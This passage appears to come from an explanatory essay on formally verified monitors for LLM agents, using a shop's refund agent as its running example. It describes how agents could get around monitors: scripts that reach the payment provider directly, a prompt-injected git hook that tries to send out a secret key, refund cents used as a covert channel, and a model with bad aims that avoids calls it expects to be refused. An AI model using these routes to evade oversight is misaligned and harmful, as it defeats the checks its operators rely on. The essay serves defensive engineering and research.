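Computer security researchers have called the first requirement complete mediation since the 1970s. It fails if the agent can act without going through the monitor. Suppose the refund agent can also run scripts, and one of the files it can read contains the shop's key for the payment provider. A script can then send a refund request directly to the provider, leaving the monitor no call to check. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a system that requires a permit for each protected effect, includes a test of this failure. With mediation disabled, the effect occurred even though every check on the normal path still worked.

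Finding all the routes is difficult. Schneider noted that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message, and there may be many, some of them obscure. Developers can also miscount the routes. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate for tool calls inside an operating system's kernel. The paper's first version claimed that all 123 paths from the agent to the system passed through the gate. A recount found 59 paths, 43 of which passed through it. *Governed MCP* withdrew the claim and disclosed six paths that still had no gate.

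*Stop Means Stop* (2026) proves that every run obeys its rules if each operation waits for the gate's permission before acting. It doesn't prove that operations do wait, but it offers three ways to make this more likely:

1. The developer puts the gate at the single point where the agent framework calls tools.
2. A program scans the code for calls that go around the gate. It misses calls whose target is chosen only at run time, as well as calls inside other people's libraries.
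3. The kernel blocks network connections to any address except the gate's.

The kernel rule is the strongest because it works without anyone finding the offending code. The shop should also keep the payment key outside the agent's environment, so a script that reaches the provider still can't log in. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a checklist of routes by type, including files, shell commands, network requests, stored memory and software installation. It claims no protection for routes that a deployment leaves out.

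### Two refunds of 20 with 30 left

Accurate records are not enough if they can change between the check and the payment. Suppose a customer paid 80 for an order and has already been refunded 50. The customer asks for 20 in a chat and again by phone, and two agents handle the requests at the same time:

| Event | Refunded total |
|---|---|
| The monitor checks the chat request: 20 ≤ 80 − 50 | 50 |
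| The monitor checks the phone request: 20 ≤ 80 − 50 | 50 |
| The first refund goes through | 70 |
| The second refund goes through | 90 |

Both checks were correct when they ran, but the shop has refunded 10 too much. The result is worse if the tool calculates each new total from the 50 it read earlier. Both calls then record 70, although the real total is 90. Another request for 10 would pass, bringing the real total to 100.

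Peng and Wu (2026) call this stale authorization in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*. In their example, a team has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10, and two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit. Both requests pass, and the team spends 11. The transfers come from different accounts, so checking only for simultaneous changes to the same account finds no conflict. Human approvals can go stale too. A shop's manager may approve a refund of 20 while 30 is left, but other refunds may have used up the 30 by the time the approval arrives. The shop has to either check the limit again at that point or reserve the 20 while the manager decides.

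Many ordinary tasks have this kind of gap between reading something and acting on it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the agent acts on something it read earlier that could have changed since. Fusing the reading and acting tools into one reduced the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the tasks timed. This makes a race less likely but still possible, because another request can arrive during the shorter gap.

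To close the gap completely, the shop has to make the check part of the change itself. In a database, the command could be:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 20
WHERE id = 'A17' AND refunded + 20 <= paid;
```

The database applies two such commands to the same order one after the other. The first raises the total to 70. The second would raise it to 90, which is more than 80, so it changes nothing. The shop then sends money only for the command that changed the record. The recorded total includes money that the shop hasn't sent yet, so it works as a reservation. If the payment provider doesn't answer, the shop must keep the reservation until it learns whether the payment went through. LeanGuard treats calls with an unknown outcome this way.

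Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared checking a condition before a write with making the condition part of the write. On a PostgreSQL database, they tested 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, and had another program change the data between the check and the write. With a separate check, unsafe writes occurred in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. When the condition was part of the write, there were none in 3,520 trials.

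A common alternative is to give each record a version number and refuse the write if the number has changed. When the surrounding software stored the number, this also prevented every unsafe write, but it blocked the action after 80% of harmless changes, while the condition in the write blocked none of these. When the model supplied the number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some models often wrote a different number from the one they had seen, and that number sometimes matched the new version.

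A condition protects only against the changes it covers. The researchers also tried five hazards that their contracts didn't cover, and all five got through. Similarly, if the shop kept its list of disputed orders in a separate table, the command above would refund a disputed order.

### Events outside the tool

A tool can fail to match its contract because its code is wrong, because its operator reports false results, or because something happens elsewhere while it runs. For example, the refund contract requires the amount paid to stay the same, but the customer's bank might reverse the original payment of 80 while a refund of 25 is in progress. The refund code works as intended, but the shop has then refunded 75 in total on an order for which it has received nothing.

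The remedy is to include such outside events in the model of the tool, as Ciliberto and colleagues require. Tools verified separately need a further check, because running one may affect a resource that developers assumed was stable when they modelled another.

A model that includes more possible events supports weaker conclusions. If the refund tool's model includes bank reversals, nobody can prove that a refund keeps the refunded total within the amount paid, because a reversal could follow any refund. The shop would have to adopt a weaker rule, such as limiting each refund to the amount still refundable when the shop issues it.

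### Safety and liveness

Even if all the premises are true, an agent that does nothing satisfies the conclusion. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) precisely defines two kinds of property that explain why. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as the set of acceptable runs.

- **Safety** means that nothing bad happens. If a run violates P, then after some finite number of its states the violation is beyond repair, and every possible continuation violates P too.
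- **Liveness** means that something good eventually happens. No finite history is beyond repair. For every finite history α, there is a continuation β such that the whole run αβ is in P.

"The refunded total never exceeds the amount paid" is a safety property, because once the shop has refunded 95 on an order of 80, no later action can undo the violation. "The shop eventually pays every refund it owes" is a liveness property, because the shop could still pay however long a customer has waited.

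Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the shop pays each approved refund exactly once" combines the safety property "the shop never pays a refund twice" with the liveness property "the shop eventually pays each approved refund". A Hoare triple is a safety property because it guarantees the postcondition only if the program finishes, while termination itself is a liveness property.

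Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is stop the agent. Such a monitor can block a wrong refund, but it can't make the agent issue one that is due. If a customer is waiting for a refund of 25, stopping the agent ensures that the refund never arrives. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a seller, once paid, may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can enforce this rule, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

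It also follows that a monitor can always enforce a safety rule by being stricter than necessary. In the extreme case, a monitor that refuses every call ensures that the agent never breaks a rule about its calls. A safety proof can therefore hold for a useless agent, and LeanGuard's losses on ordinary DTap tasks show that this is a practical problem.

A monitor can't enforce a deadline by stopping the agent. "The shop pays within 14 days" is a safety property, because on day 15 the violation is permanent, but the deadline will pass even if the agent is stopped. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, extend Schneider's analysis to such cases by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. To meet the deadline, the shop needs trusted software that acts by itself, such as a scheduled program that issues any approved refund still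 unpaid on day 13. The Airlock's control step works like this when a contract reaches its deadline.

### Theorems that hold for every model

These proofs, including Theorem 1 of Ciliberto and colleagues, hold for any calls the model might request. The test software for *CONTINUITY* creates the attacks directly instead of running a language model, because the design assumes that whatever plans the calls is hostile.

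A theorem that holds whatever the model does gives no information about the model. It is equally true of an honest model and one trying to rob the shop that uses it, so the shop can't use the theorem to tell which it has. The theorem also isn't evidence that the model reasons well or tells the truth. A log with no refused calls is only weak evidence of good aims, since a model with bad aims might avoid any call it expected the monitor to refuse.

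An agent can do harm using only permitted calls. It could respect the refund limit and still refund every order in full, including those of customers who never asked. It can also do harm without calling any tool. If it tells a customer who is owed 30 that no refund is possible, the customer may lose the money. The consequences can be worse in medicine. In LeanGuard's tests on DTap, five categories of direct medical attack still succeeded between 21.4% and 37.0% of the time. They included manipulating a diagnosis and ignoring allergies, which an agent can do in its reply alone.

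### Command shells and other general-purpose tools

A contract can describe the refund tool's one intended effect. A command shell, however, runs any command the agent writes. Its schema might be a single string, and an accurate postcondition would be something like "any file this account can change may now be different, and any server it can reach may have received data". That postcondition is too weak to prove that the shop's orders are unchanged, but a narrower one would be false for some commands.

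A list of permitted commands only partly limits what an agent can do, because a permitted command may run other code. For example, `git commit` saves changes to a code repository, but it can also run a script stored there, known as a hook. No program can determine in advance what every possible script will do.

LeanGuard stops any call whose effects it can't determine. Such calls, including general shell commands, made up 13% of the calls it stopped during DTap attacks. Stopping them is safe, but it limits programming agents, which can't do much without a shell.

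Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, put the monitor at the edge of a virtual machine in which the agent runs. There, a tool call, a shell command and a script all produce the same kinds of event, namely file operations and network requests, so the shell needs no contract of its own. The monitor can release an effect, refuse it or hold it for later. In one example, a web page persuades the agent to install a malicious hook:

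1. The policy can't establish whether the hook is legitimate, so the monitor writes it only to a copy of the files that the agent can use.
2. The agent continues working and commits its changes, which runs the hook.
3. The hook tries to send the user's secret key to an outside server, and the policy refuses the request.
4. A language model or a person reviews the held change in the light of this attempt and discards the hook.

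A monitor limited to an immediate yes or no would have had to decide in the first step, before there was any evidence. KAIROS can hold an effect and release it later, so it can enforce some rules that the kind of monitor Schneider studied can't.

KAIROS guarantees that no effect leaves the virtual machine until the monitor releases it, even if the agent is malicious. The guarantee assumes that the machine has no other channels to the outside, that the host and monitor work correctly, and that the model's provider doesn't cooperate with the attacker. KAIROS doesn't guarantee that the monitor releases the right effects. The monitor tracks where data came from, but an agent can disguise the data, and an attacker may be able to mislead the language model that reviews held effects.

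On AgentDojo, KAIROS reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, while agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without protection. In a strict version, the monitor refused everything the policy couldn't approve by itself. Attack success was about the same, but agents completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks.

The shop could give its agent a shell inside such a machine, keep the payment key outside, and allow refund requests to leave only through the refund tool. The agent could then run any script it liked, and the refund limit would still hold. But it could still leak information. If it is allowed to choose the cents in each refund, it could spell out a customer's private data, with 1 cent for A, 2 for B and so on, and every refund would satisfy the contract. Hempel and colleagues exclude covert channels like this one from their guarantees, along with harm done by the agent's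 text.

### Useful limits and false assurance

The best argument for guarantees of this kind is that they don't depend on the model working correctly. The refund limit still holds if the premises are true, even if a provider updates the model, an attacker hijacks it, or training has given it bad aims. Replacing the model doesn't require checking the premises again.

The guarantee also lets the shop calculate its worst-case loss in advance. With 1,000 orders of 80 each and no refunds so far, the agent can refund at most 80,000. That would be a disaster, so the shop can add a second rule that limits total refunds to 500 a day. A success rate measured on test tasks doesn't limit the loss when an attacker chooses the requests.

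Critics can reply that the words "formally verified" encourage people to trust the whole agent. *Stop Means Stop* acknowledges a related objection, that its theorem merely proves that a gate enforcing certain rules enforces those rules. The objection has some force, because most of the risk is in the premises. If the shop is 95% sure of each of the four premises, the probability that all four hold could be as low as 80% (1 − 4 × 0.05), however rigorous the proof. The withdrawn claim in *Governed MCP* shows that developers can be wrong about a premise they thought they had established. The proof could even increase the total risk if it led the shop to give the agent more tools or review fewer conversations. These papers don't test whether people respond this way.

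This objection is stronger against the label "verified agent" than against the monitor. Without the monitor, the shop would know just as little about the model and would have no refund limit. The limit is worth having as long as the shop doesn't drop other safeguards because of it, especially those against wrong recipients and false statements. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend recording each remaining assumption and who is responsible for it. For the shop, the payment provider might be responsible for the spending limits and the shop's own engineers for the location of the payment key. A customer or auditor could then question a specific assumption, which is harder when the shop advertises only a verified agent.

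## Turning natural-language rules into formal conditions

The shop can test its payment route and its database, but whether its rules are right depends on what the shop meant by them. Lean can check that a call satisfies a formal rule, but not that the rule matches the sentence it came from, because the sentence has no formal meaning to compare it with. Someone has to translate the sentence, and two translations can differ even if neither contains a mistake.

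### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose the shop's policy includes the sentence "refund faulty items returned within a reasonable time", and three programmers each write a formal rule for it. A customer's kettle arrives on 1 March and stops working on 10 April. The customer posts it back on 12 April, and the shop receives it on 20 April, 50 days after delivery.

| Reading | Formal rule, in days | The kettle |
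|---|---|---|
| The time runs from delivery | refund → (faulty and received − delivered ≤ 30) | refund forbidden |
| The time runs from noticing the fault | refund → (faulty and posted − noticed ≤ 14) | refund allowed |
| The shop owes a refund | (faulty and received − delivered ≤ 60) → eventually refund | refund required |

If the kettle had been broken on arrival and back at the shop within a week, the shop could have refunded it under any of these rules. Tests with only easy cases like this would not reveal how the rules differ. The last rule places no limit on refunds for items that work, and a monitor that can only refuse calls cannot enforce it. LeanGuard could enforce either of the other two, and its proofs would be equally valid for both.

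### Why the sentence is hard to formalize

Part of the problem is that the sentence doesn't specify when the time starts or whether the shop *may* or *must* give a refund. The shop can fix this ambiguity by choosing one meaning and rewriting the sentence to state it.

The word "reasonable" is harder, because the shop may know what it means and still be unable to give a number. A week is a long time to keep faulty flowers, but a customer who buys a winter coat in June may not discover a broken zip until November. A 30-day limit makes the rule easy to check but also changes it. The experts in proof-carrying contracts can preserve the judgement by recording a person's or a model's verdict as a fact.

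Some facts come up only in conversation. The shop's database contains the delivery date, but not the day the customer noticed the fault or whether they dropped the kettle. Something has to turn "it died just after Easter" into a date before a monitor can apply the rule. Sankar and colleagues exclude a similar step, converting free conversation into a record of consent, from LeanGuard's guarantee.

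Finally, a rule can fail in a situation that nobody foresaw. Suppose the manufacturer announces that the kettle can catch fire and tells customers to throw it away. Nobody can return it, so the first two rules forbid a refund that the shop would probably want to pay. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), compare the objectives that people give AI systems to such contracts. They argue that human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply implied terms. A shop assistant would understand that the recall justifies an exception, but a monitor applies the rule as written. Ciliberto and colleagues cite this work when they acknowledge that enforcement can't repair an agreement whose terms are wrong.

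The shop can send refused refunds to a person, who may notice the recall. An unforeseen case that the rule allows is more dangerous, because the shop pays the refund before anyone reviews it.

### How Sankar and colleagues wrote LeanGuard's rules

Sankar and colleagues started from τ²-bench's written policies for retail, airline and telecom agents. A language model drafted the Lean definitions, and people reviewed and corrected them. The result has 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. The retail rules average about 6 lines each and the airline rules about 21.

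The researchers formalized only requirements that a monitor can enforce at a tool call. They left out, for example, a requirement to collect all items before an exchange and a limit on the total mobile data an agent may add to a customer's plan. The data limit looks easy to formalize with a counter, so an omission doesn't always mean that a requirement is hard to formalize.

The language model that judged the finished runs against the written policies, Qwen3.8-27B, flagged 5.6% of runs with LeanGuard and no feedback (75 of 1,346), compared with 9.7% of unguarded runs. It is tempting to read 5.6% as the gap between the written and formal policies, but the reasons for the flags don't support this. In the two guarded conditions together, the judge flagged 182 calls:

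| What the judge objected to | Calls |
|---|---|
| Consent, where LeanGuard had a recorded confirmation | 71 |
| A rule that LeanGuard had checked using facts the judge couldn't see | 37 |
| A transfer to a human agent | 23 |
| The order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 23 |
| Consent, where LeanGuard requires no confirmation | 18 |
| Something else, including calls that changed nothing | 10 |

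The first two rows, 59% of the calls, concern subjects that the Lean policy has a rule for. The written policy doesn't regulate the order of requests. So the 5.6% includes errors by the judge, and it may also miss real gaps, because the judge can overlook violations and is one of the models being tested. The 9.7% doesn't measure the gap either, since it includes violations that LeanGuard would have stopped. To measure the gap, someone would have to compare each sentence of the written policy with the Lean rules and look for cases where they differ.

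### Amazon's policy checker

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks. It tests a chatbot's answers, not its tool calls, but it also has to translate a written policy into logic. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads the policy in pieces and writes variables and rules for an SMT solver. Software merges variables that seem to mean the same thing.
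2. People can inspect, test and correct the rules.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into a premise and a conclusion. Like Contract2Tool, they have to use a fixed vocabulary, in this case the policy's variables.
4. The solver checks whether the translations agree. By default, all three must.
5. The product accepts the answer only if the conclusion follows from the premise and the rules.

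The researchers tested this on 563 questions with answers, three times each, using rules that nobody had reviewed. They also tried a single translation, and a panel of three language-model judges that used no logic:

| Method | Correct answers accepted, of 1,131 | Other answers accepted, of 558 |
|---|---|---|
| Three translations that agree | 169 | 10 |
| One translation | 317 | 27 |
| Three judges that agree | 366 | 30 |

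Requiring agreement prevented most wrong approvals but also nearly halved the number of correct ones. An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4%, which is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals (1 − 10/1,689). A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. Of the 179 answers the product accepted, about one in 18 was wrong.

AWS's launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. In An and colleagues' test, the product recognized only 14.9% of correct answers, and 42.4% of its decisions were right. The advertised figure may come from a different test or describe something closer to soundness.

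An and colleagues defend the low acceptance rate by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm than a delay, and that a person or a model can deal with a rejected answer. When a model revised rejected answers about six businesses' policies, the accepted share rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. But the same checker evaluated the revisions, so the increase doesn't show that the new answers were right.

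Several hours of human review of the rules for Ryanair's refund policy raised the number of correct answers accepted from 11 to 20 of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 of 18. The reviewers may have seen up to two-thirds of these test cases while they worked, so the improvement on new questions could be smaller.

The Ryanair policy shows how a translation can go wrong when each sentence looks right. Early on, the document rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Later it lists exceptions. The language model wrote both parts as absolute rules:

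- (flight operated and passenger didn't travel) → no refund
- passenger was denied boarding → refund

If the airline turns a passenger away from a flight that then leaves, the passenger meets both conditions, so the rules contradict each other. The solver detected this and identified the two rules, so the reviewers knew where to add the exception. The policy also offers a refund if the flight is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who waited and then travelled qualifies. The solver couldn't resolve this because either reading is consistent, so someone at the airline has to choose.

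In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026), AWS announced tools that reduce the manual work of improving a policy and acknowledged that the results depend on how well the policy is defined.

### Coverage, correct verdicts and fidelity

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates rules for tool calls into Cedar, a language for access policies. The rules come from an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Earlier researchers had programmed 23 of them by hand. In the new system, Gemini 3 Pro writes the Cedar rules, and a program rejects those with syntax errors, contradictions or no effect. A second language model compares the rules with the original text, and Gemini revises them.

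Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs through the finished rules. In ordinary tasks where the hand-written guard was already active, the Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change something. They interpret this as evidence that the translation covers more of the policy. But a rule that refused every change would have blocked all 86, so the result doesn't show whether the translation is faithful or far too strict. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before each change. These rules may be correct translations, and the recorded agents may never have taken either step.

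Other studies report higher scores for easier tasks. In *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026), an agent that translated 203 logic problems for a solver got 86.7% of the answers right, compared with 73.9% for an agent that reasoned in words. These figures count right answers, so a wrong translation can still score if it happens to lead to the right answer. *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) reports that a verifier could prove between 83% and 95% of model-written specifications for C programs. As with the faulty refund tool, code may satisfy a specification that doesn't describe the intended behavior.

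*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes training a small model to imitate a large one to make translation cheaper, and reports better accuracy at a fifth to a twentieth of the cost. An automatic process produces the training pairs of sentences and formulas without human labelling, so the small model could also learn the large one's translation errors.

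### Translating the formula back

A developer who doesn't have a correct formula to compare with can still look for signs of error. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, do this by translating back and forth:

1. A language model translates the rule into a formula.
2. A separate call, which doesn't see the original rule, translates the formula into English.
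3. Another call translates that English into a second formula.
4. An SMT solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

They tried this on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When the formulas differed, a model identified the step that had failed and the system redid it, up to three times. This raised agreement to between 79% and 86% when one model performed every step.

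Disagreement doesn't prove that the first formula is wrong, because the meaning may have changed in a later step. One of the researchers judged 25 of the first formulas without seeing the solver's results. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed the check were faithful to the law, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had one detail wrong. The sample is too small for exact rates, but it suggests that many failures are false alarms.

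The check also misses errors that survive the round trip. Suppose the model drops the word "faulty" from the shop's rule and writes

refund → received − delivered ≤ 30.

The English version becomes "refund only items received within 30 days of delivery", and the second formula is the same as the first. The solver therefore finds them equivalent, although both would allow refunds for working kettles. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare the original wording with the English version and found signs of changed meaning in about 16% of the rules that had passed, though that model is unreliable on legal text.

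For 26 of the rules, at least one model never reached agreement under any repair method the researchers compared. Typical problems were exceptions, nested conditions, limits that depended on another quantity, and concepts missing from the vocabulary. The Ryanair policy, for example, contains an exception.

### Test cases, independent translations and human review

A solver can also generate test cases from the formal rules. For example, it might generate a case in which an item reached the shop 50 days after delivery, and derive that the rules forbid a refund. A person then checks whether that result is right. The solver derives the result by logic, so if the person disagrees, the error must be in the rules. Generated cases can't reveal a distinction that the rules have no variable for, such as whether an item was recalled. AWS recommends question-and-answer tests for the separate step of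 translating a conversation into the policy's variables.

Comparing independent translations is a good way to find ambiguity. If one model counts from delivery and another from the day the customer noticed the fault, the solver can produce a case where they disagree, such as the kettle. Someone at the shop can answer a question about the kettle more easily than one about two formulas. AWS's product shows such a case when its translations of an answer differ.

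*AudAgent* (2025), a system that checks agents against privacy policies, has several models formalize the policy and merges their versions by voting. Voting produces a single rule, but it can hide ambiguity in the original wording. If two of three models count from delivery, the merged rule does too, whatever the shop meant. If all the models misread a rule the same way, neither voting nor comparing their versions will expose the error.

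People can in principle catch any of these errors, but long policies make this difficult. An and colleagues generated 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. A reviewer who reads the rules one at a time can easily miss a conflict between two of them. AWS's product uses fixed templates to display each rule in English for reviewers who don't read logic. A language model would write more natural English, but it might add a condition that the formula lacks. Even a careful reviewer can't settle what "reasonable" means unless the shop has given them the authority to decide.

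### Grading outcomes instead of formalizing every rule

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a method that leaves some rules in natural language. Each contract covers a whole agent run and has five parts: the required evidence and authority, the requests covered, a class of acceptable outcomes, a procedure for grading runs, and limits on things like time and cost.

For the kettle, the acceptable outcomes might be to pay the refund, to ask the customer when the fault appeared, or to pass the case to a person with an explanation. The agent can choose any of them and take the steps in any order unless the contract requires a particular one. It must not guess a missing date. Song's contracts distinguish a missing record from one that contains zero. In one example, a program needs 600 kW of power from two data centres. One has 400 kW available, and the other has no record. If the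 program used the common shortcut of treating the missing record as zero, it would report a shortage of 200 kW. The contract requires it to report insufficient evidence instead.

Grading has two parts, and a run must pass both. Ordinary code checks exact conditions, such as the refund limit. A language model with a written rubric grades the rest, such as whether the agent had a sensible reason to accept a return after seven weeks. If a grader can't decide whether a run followed a safety rule, the run fails. If the undecided rule is about quality, Song leaves the run out of the score and reports it separately.

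Before a release, the developer runs each test case three to five times, and the case passes only if every run does. For safety rules, every case must pass. With 20 safety cases and five runs each, an agent that breaks a rule in 2% of runs, independently, would pass only 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). An agent that breaks it in 0.1% of runs would pass 90% of the time. This test therefore catches frequent failures but usually misses rare ones, whereas a monitor can block every call that breaks a formal rule.

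There is no evidence yet about how well the method works with real agents. Song's first case study, the data-centre program, contains no language model, and Song states that the numbers in the second are invented for illustration.

Grading with a model instead of a formal rule has several drawbacks. A formal rule always gives the same verdict on the same facts, and a proof about it can cover every possible case, whereas a model's grade is evidence about only one run and may change if that run is graded again. Song notes that graders can share the biases of the models they grade, so an agent and its grader might both accept the same false excuse. The grader may also lack important facts, as LeanGuard's judge did. If the provider updates the grading model, the shop's standard can change without anyone editing the policy. A grade given after a live run also comes too late to stop the refund.

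Song therefore uses code for every rule about safety, authority and missing evidence, and checks the graders against experts' labels. At least two experts label a sample independently. If they keep disagreeing, the rule is probably ambiguous and goes back to its owner. Two managers who disagree about the kettle would expose the same ambiguity as the three formal rules.

The shop could combine the two approaches by having a monitor refuse any refund that exceeds the amount left on the order or is for an item delivered more than a year ago. A person or a model would decide what is reasonable within that year. A wrong judgement about one order could then cost the shop no more than the customer had paid for it.
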